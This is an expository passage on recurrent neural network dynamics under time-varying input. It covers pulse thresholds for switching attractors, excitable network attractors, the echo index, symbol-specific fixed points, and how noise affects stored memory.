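A fixed point is defined for an input held constant. If the input changes before the state settles, the dynamics under the first input determine only how fast and in what direction the state moves while that input lasts. Where the state ends up also depends on its position when the input changes and on the attractor landscape under the next input.

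### How long a pulse has to last

With no input, the single self-exciting unit with w = 2 can rest at −0.958. An input of b = 1 is well past the critical value of 0.533, so while it is on, the only attractor is at 0.995. Suppose the input switches from 0 to 1 and back again:

| Length of the pulse, in time constants | x when the pulse ends | Final x |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.18 | −0.958 |
| 2.5 | 0.19 | 0.958 |

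The two pulses have different effects because only the longer one carries the state past zero, which is the basin boundary once the input is off. The fixed points at b = 1 cannot explain the difference, since they are the same for both pulses.

The shortest effective pulse therefore lasts as long as the state takes to move from −0.958 to 0:

T = ∫ dx / (tanh(2x + b) − x), from x = −0.958 to x = 0.

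For b = 1 this is about 2.24 time constants. Other strengths give:

| Input b | Shortest effective pulse |
|---|---|
| 0.533 or less | None |
| 0.54 | 41 |
| 0.6 | 11 |
| 1 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 0.82 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 |

An input just above the critical value takes a long time to switch the network because of the slow passage described earlier. However strong the input is, tanh never exceeds one, so x cannot rise faster than 1 − x. A pulse shorter than ln 1.958, or 0.67 time constants, therefore cannot switch the network at any strength.

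A failed pulse can still affect the next one. One time constant after the pulse of length 2 ends, the state has fallen back only to −0.41. A second pulse of the same strength then needs to last only 0.58 time constants to succeed. Assuming that each pulse starts from the resting attractor would overestimate this duration.

### The smallest push that causes a switch

If the pulses are very short and the gaps between them are long, the frozen system without input explains nearly all of the network's behaviour. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi built their analysis in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* around this case. Their networks had to store two bits. At each step, there was a 10 percent chance that one of the two inputs would be +1 or −1, which set the corresponding bit. Otherwise both inputs were zero.

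They define the excitability threshold as the smallest distance the state has to move from one attractor to enter the basin of another. In the one-unit network it is 0.958 in both directions. They call the attractors, together with the connections that pushes of a given size can activate, an excitable network attractor. One can draw it as a graph with an arrow for each possible switch.

The thresholds can differ between the two directions. In a two-unit network designed by hand, leaving a state in which the units had opposite signs took a push of 0.49, but returning to it took 1.39. Strengthening the connections between the units moved saddles toward the opposite-sign states until the saddles and states met and vanished in saddle-node bifurcations. As in the one-unit network, a shrinking distance between a saddle and an attractor is a sign that the attractor is about to disappear.

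In a large network, inputs may be unable to push the state along the shortest path out of a basin. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi therefore recorded how pulses moved the state near each attractor, and found the few directions that accounted for most of this movement. They started the network from a grid of states along those directions, ran it without input, and noted which attractor each state reached. They used the nearest grid point that reached another attractor to estimate the threshold for that switch.

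They applied the method to trained networks of 500 units. In one accurate network, the attractors all lay close to a plane, but the pulses pushed the state out of that plane, and switching between attractors required a third dimension. A plot of the two dimensions with the most variance would not have shown how the network switched.

Another network had a low average error but occasionally made a visible mistake. The search found two unwanted attractors. Once, when the network should have output (−1, −1), it entered the basin of an unwanted attractor and output (−0.84, −0.40). It still responded properly to later pulses from there, so the mistake did not persist.

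The graph may also help predict how well a network tolerates noise. Two networks had nearly the same training error, but one had unwanted connections that were fairly easy to activate. Its performance broke down at a noise standard deviation of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the other. This is consistent with the graph predicting noise tolerance, but two networks are too few to establish a general relationship.

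The method covers only pulses that last one step. Even among these, one in ten arrives immediately after another, before the state has settled. Longer or more frequent inputs require a different way to describe what the network can remember.

### Counting responses with the echo index

Suppose two copies of a network start in different states and receive the same input sequence. If their states converge, the network has lost the information about its starting state, but if they stay apart, the network retains some of that information, even though neither copy ever reaches a fixed point.

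Ceni, Ashwin, Livi and Claire Postlethwaite quantify this idea with the echo index in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*. A response is a sequence of states that follows the network's rule at every step and extends indefinitely into the past and future. It is stable if nearby states converge to it at a rate that does not depend on when they start. The echo index is the number of stable responses, provided that they stay a minimum distance apart and that almost every starting state converges to one of them.

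For a constant input, if the only attractors are fixed points, the echo index is the number of attractors. For a changing input, the index depends on the whole input sequence, so the same network can have an index of 1 for one sequence and 2 for another. Older work on networks with random recurrent weights required a single response to each input sequence, called the echo state property, for reliable computation. But a network that keeps a running total modulo N needs N responses to the same input sequence, one for each starting total.

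The size of the inputs can change the index. Ceni and colleagues show this with one unit,

x(t+1) = tanh(1.01 x(t) + w u(t+1)),

where u is random between −1 and 1 and w sets the input's strength. With no input, the unit has attractors at about ±0.17, and its critical input is about 0.0007. They started it from ten states at each of three strengths:

| Strength w | Stable responses | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
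| 0.0006 | 2 | Stays near one of the two attractors |
| 0.01 | 1 | Moves back and forth between the places where they were |
| 0.05 | 1 | Wanders around zero |

Below the critical input, no sequence of inputs can make the unit switch. Above it, a single strong input is rarely enough, for the same reason that short pulses fail. But if the inputs are independent and random, a long enough run in one direction will eventually occur and bring all the starting states together. Just above the critical value, this could take a very long time, so the unit might appear to be a reliable memory in a short test.

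Large inputs normally reduce the index to one. If they drive every unit far enough into saturation, the gains become so low that all differences between states shrink. The index is therefore also sensitive to inputs in the distant past and future. Ceni and colleagues prove that adding large inputs outside any finite stretch of a sequence can reduce the index to one, even if the stretch itself is unchanged. A finite recording therefore cannot establish the index unless there is a limit on the inputs that might come before or after it.

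They also trained a network of 500 units to copy one of two continuously changing signals. Brief pulses indicated which one to copy. Pulses of each kind came about 100 steps apart on average, so the network had to remember the context between them. Without pulses, each of 100 random starting states converged to one of two responses, one for each context. Both responses kept changing because the signals did. The response the network followed encoded the context, and no state in either response had to be a fixed point.

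### A fixed point for each symbol

When the input is a sequence of symbols, each symbol has its own frozen system. In *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with RNNs*, DelMastro, Arora and colleagues (2023) studied networks of 32 tanh units that received a random symbol at every step. The networks had to track a clock that was not part of their input and that divided time into ten-step "days". Symbol *a* required one output during the first half of the day and another during the second, while symbol *b* always required the same output.

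Early in training, each symbol had one stable fixed point. If the researchers repeated one symbol, the state settled at that symbol's fixed point, whatever the time of day had been. The networks soon learned the correct response to b but could only guess for a.

As training continued, the state began to spiral toward the fixed points, which now had a complex pair of eigenvalues. The spiral decayed more and more slowly until the modulus of the eigenvalues passed one and the points became unstable. The state then circled them about once every ten steps. Across 15 training runs, accuracy rose past 75 percent, on average, when this modulus was close to one.

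The change matters because the modulus determines how quickly an oscillation decays. At a modulus of 0.9, 35 percent of an oscillation remains after one day and 0.2 percent after the 60 steps of a training sequence. At 0.99, 55 percent remains after 60 steps, but 16 percent after 180. When DelMastro and colleagues trained on sequences of 180 steps, the modulus was higher at the point where accuracy passed 75 percent. They note that longer sequences also require a more precise period.

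In the trained networks, the states visited during the task formed two rings. The latest symbol determined which ring the state was on, and the time of day determined its position around that ring. The fixed points were therefore useful for locating the state, even though it never settled at them. But the frozen systems alone do not show that the network still tracks the time of day after the symbol changes. To do this, the state must keep its position around the ring when it switches rings. A simple way to achieve this could be to stack the rings one above the other, so that a new symbol moves the state at right angles to its rotation.

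Weight changes during training caused the bifurcation in this study. In a trained network, both unstable points are always present, and a new symbol only changes which one the state circles.

A second task depended on the time since the last symbol. Here the researchers found four stable points: one for each symbol and two for the blank input between symbols. The second blank-input point appeared during training, when accuracy on the time-dependent symbol began to improve. After a symbol, the state took several steps to reach one of the blank-input points, so its remaining distance from that point indicated how much time had passed.

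### Alternating between two inputs

Switching between inputs can also create a memory that does not exist under either input alone. For example, the input to the one-unit network with w = 2 might alternate between 0.6 and −0.6. Both values exceed the critical input in magnitude, so if the input is held at either value, the network has a single attractor, at 0.989 for 0.6 and −0.989 for −0.6.

If each input lasts 20 time constants, the state has time to swing from one side to the other, and every starting state ends up in the same repeating swing. If each input lasts only five time constants, the state turns back before it gets across, and it keeps moving either between 0.73 and 0.99 or between −0.73 and −0.99. The network then has two stable responses and can store one bit, although holding either input constant would eventually erase it. The two responses give way to one when each input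 lasts about 13 time constants.

The average input does not predict how many stable responses the unit has. With the input held at zero, the unit has two attractors, but when the input alternates between 1 and −1, which also averages zero, it has only one stable response, however fast the alternation. When the alternation is very fast, the state stays close to zero, where inputs of ±1 reduce the slope of tanh to 0.42. This lowers the loop gain to 0.84, too low to maintain either memory. The random cue in the low-rank network removed attractors in much the same way, but it varied across units instead of over time.

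Eigenvalues can mislead in a similar way. Suppose two units in a discrete-time network excite each other with weights of 2 and themselves with weights of 0.5. One input gives the first unit a gain of 1 and the second a gain of 0.05, and another input does the reverse. Under either input alone, the eigenvalues are 0.77 and −0.24, so small disturbances die out. If the inputs alternate at every step, a disturbance in the second unit can grow about fourfold every two steps. It doubles as it passes to the first unit and doubles again as it passes back, because it reaches each unit when that unit's gain is 1.

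Ceni and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. If every available input shrinks the distance between any two states in a convex region, and no input moves the state out of it, then every input sequence has exactly one response there. The test uses the largest singular value of the Jacobian, which measures the greatest growth possible in one step. In the two-unit example, this value is above two, even though both eigenvalues are well below one.

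### Noise and moving boundaries

The same reasoning applies to noise. Suppose that, near a fixed point, each step reduces a disturbance to at most a fraction M of its size, and noise then moves the state by at most γ. The distance d from the fixed point satisfies

d(t+1) ≤ M d(t) + γ,

so it eventually stays within about γ/(1 − M). With M = 0.9 and γ = 0.01, this distance is 0.1. The fixed point has become a moving reference trajectory, and all nearby starting states converge to it if they receive the same noise. The argument requires the whole neighbourhood to lie within the region where distances shrink. It fails close to a saddle-node bifurcation, where M approaches one and the bound grows without limit.

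The basin boundary also moves as the input changes. Ceni and colleagues studied a network of two uncoupled units with an input that switched at random between two values. With the input held at either value, the network had two attractors and a saddle. Under the switching input, it had two stable responses, whose basins were separated at each step by a horizontal line. States extremely close to the line followed it for a long time before leaving. Two starting states that differed by 10⁻¹¹ stayed together for about 230 steps and then went to different responses.

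The position of this boundary depends on inputs that have not arrived yet. In their example, one input alone would put the boundary at −0.32 and the other at 0.32. A state above 0.32 will follow the upper response whatever comes next, and a state below −0.32 will follow the lower one. A state between these values can follow either response, depending on the rest of the sequence.

The one-unit network with w = 2 shows when such a boundary remains useful. Let its input fluctuate in any way within a fixed limit:

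| Limit on the input | Range of the lower response | States whose outcome depends on later inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.958 | Only 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.978 to −0.908 | −0.311 to 0.311 |
| 0.5 | −0.986 to −0.802 | −0.585 to 0.585 |

Noise cannot move a settled state into the other basin as long as there is a gap between the last two columns. The gap closes when the limit reaches the critical input. If the limit exceeds the critical input, the network keeps the memory only if the fluctuations are too brief to act as an effective pulse.

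Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a switch is always possible. Marraffa and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming bounded noise, but that assumption cannot give the rate of rare errors. A standard approximation gives this rate for the one-unit network. With white noise that by itself would spread x by σ√t after t time constants, the average time before a switch is about 260 time constants for σ = 0.3 and about 24,000 for σ = 0.2. If a trial lasts 26 time constants, the stronger noise would erase a stored bit in about one trial in ten, and the weaker noise in about one in a thousand.
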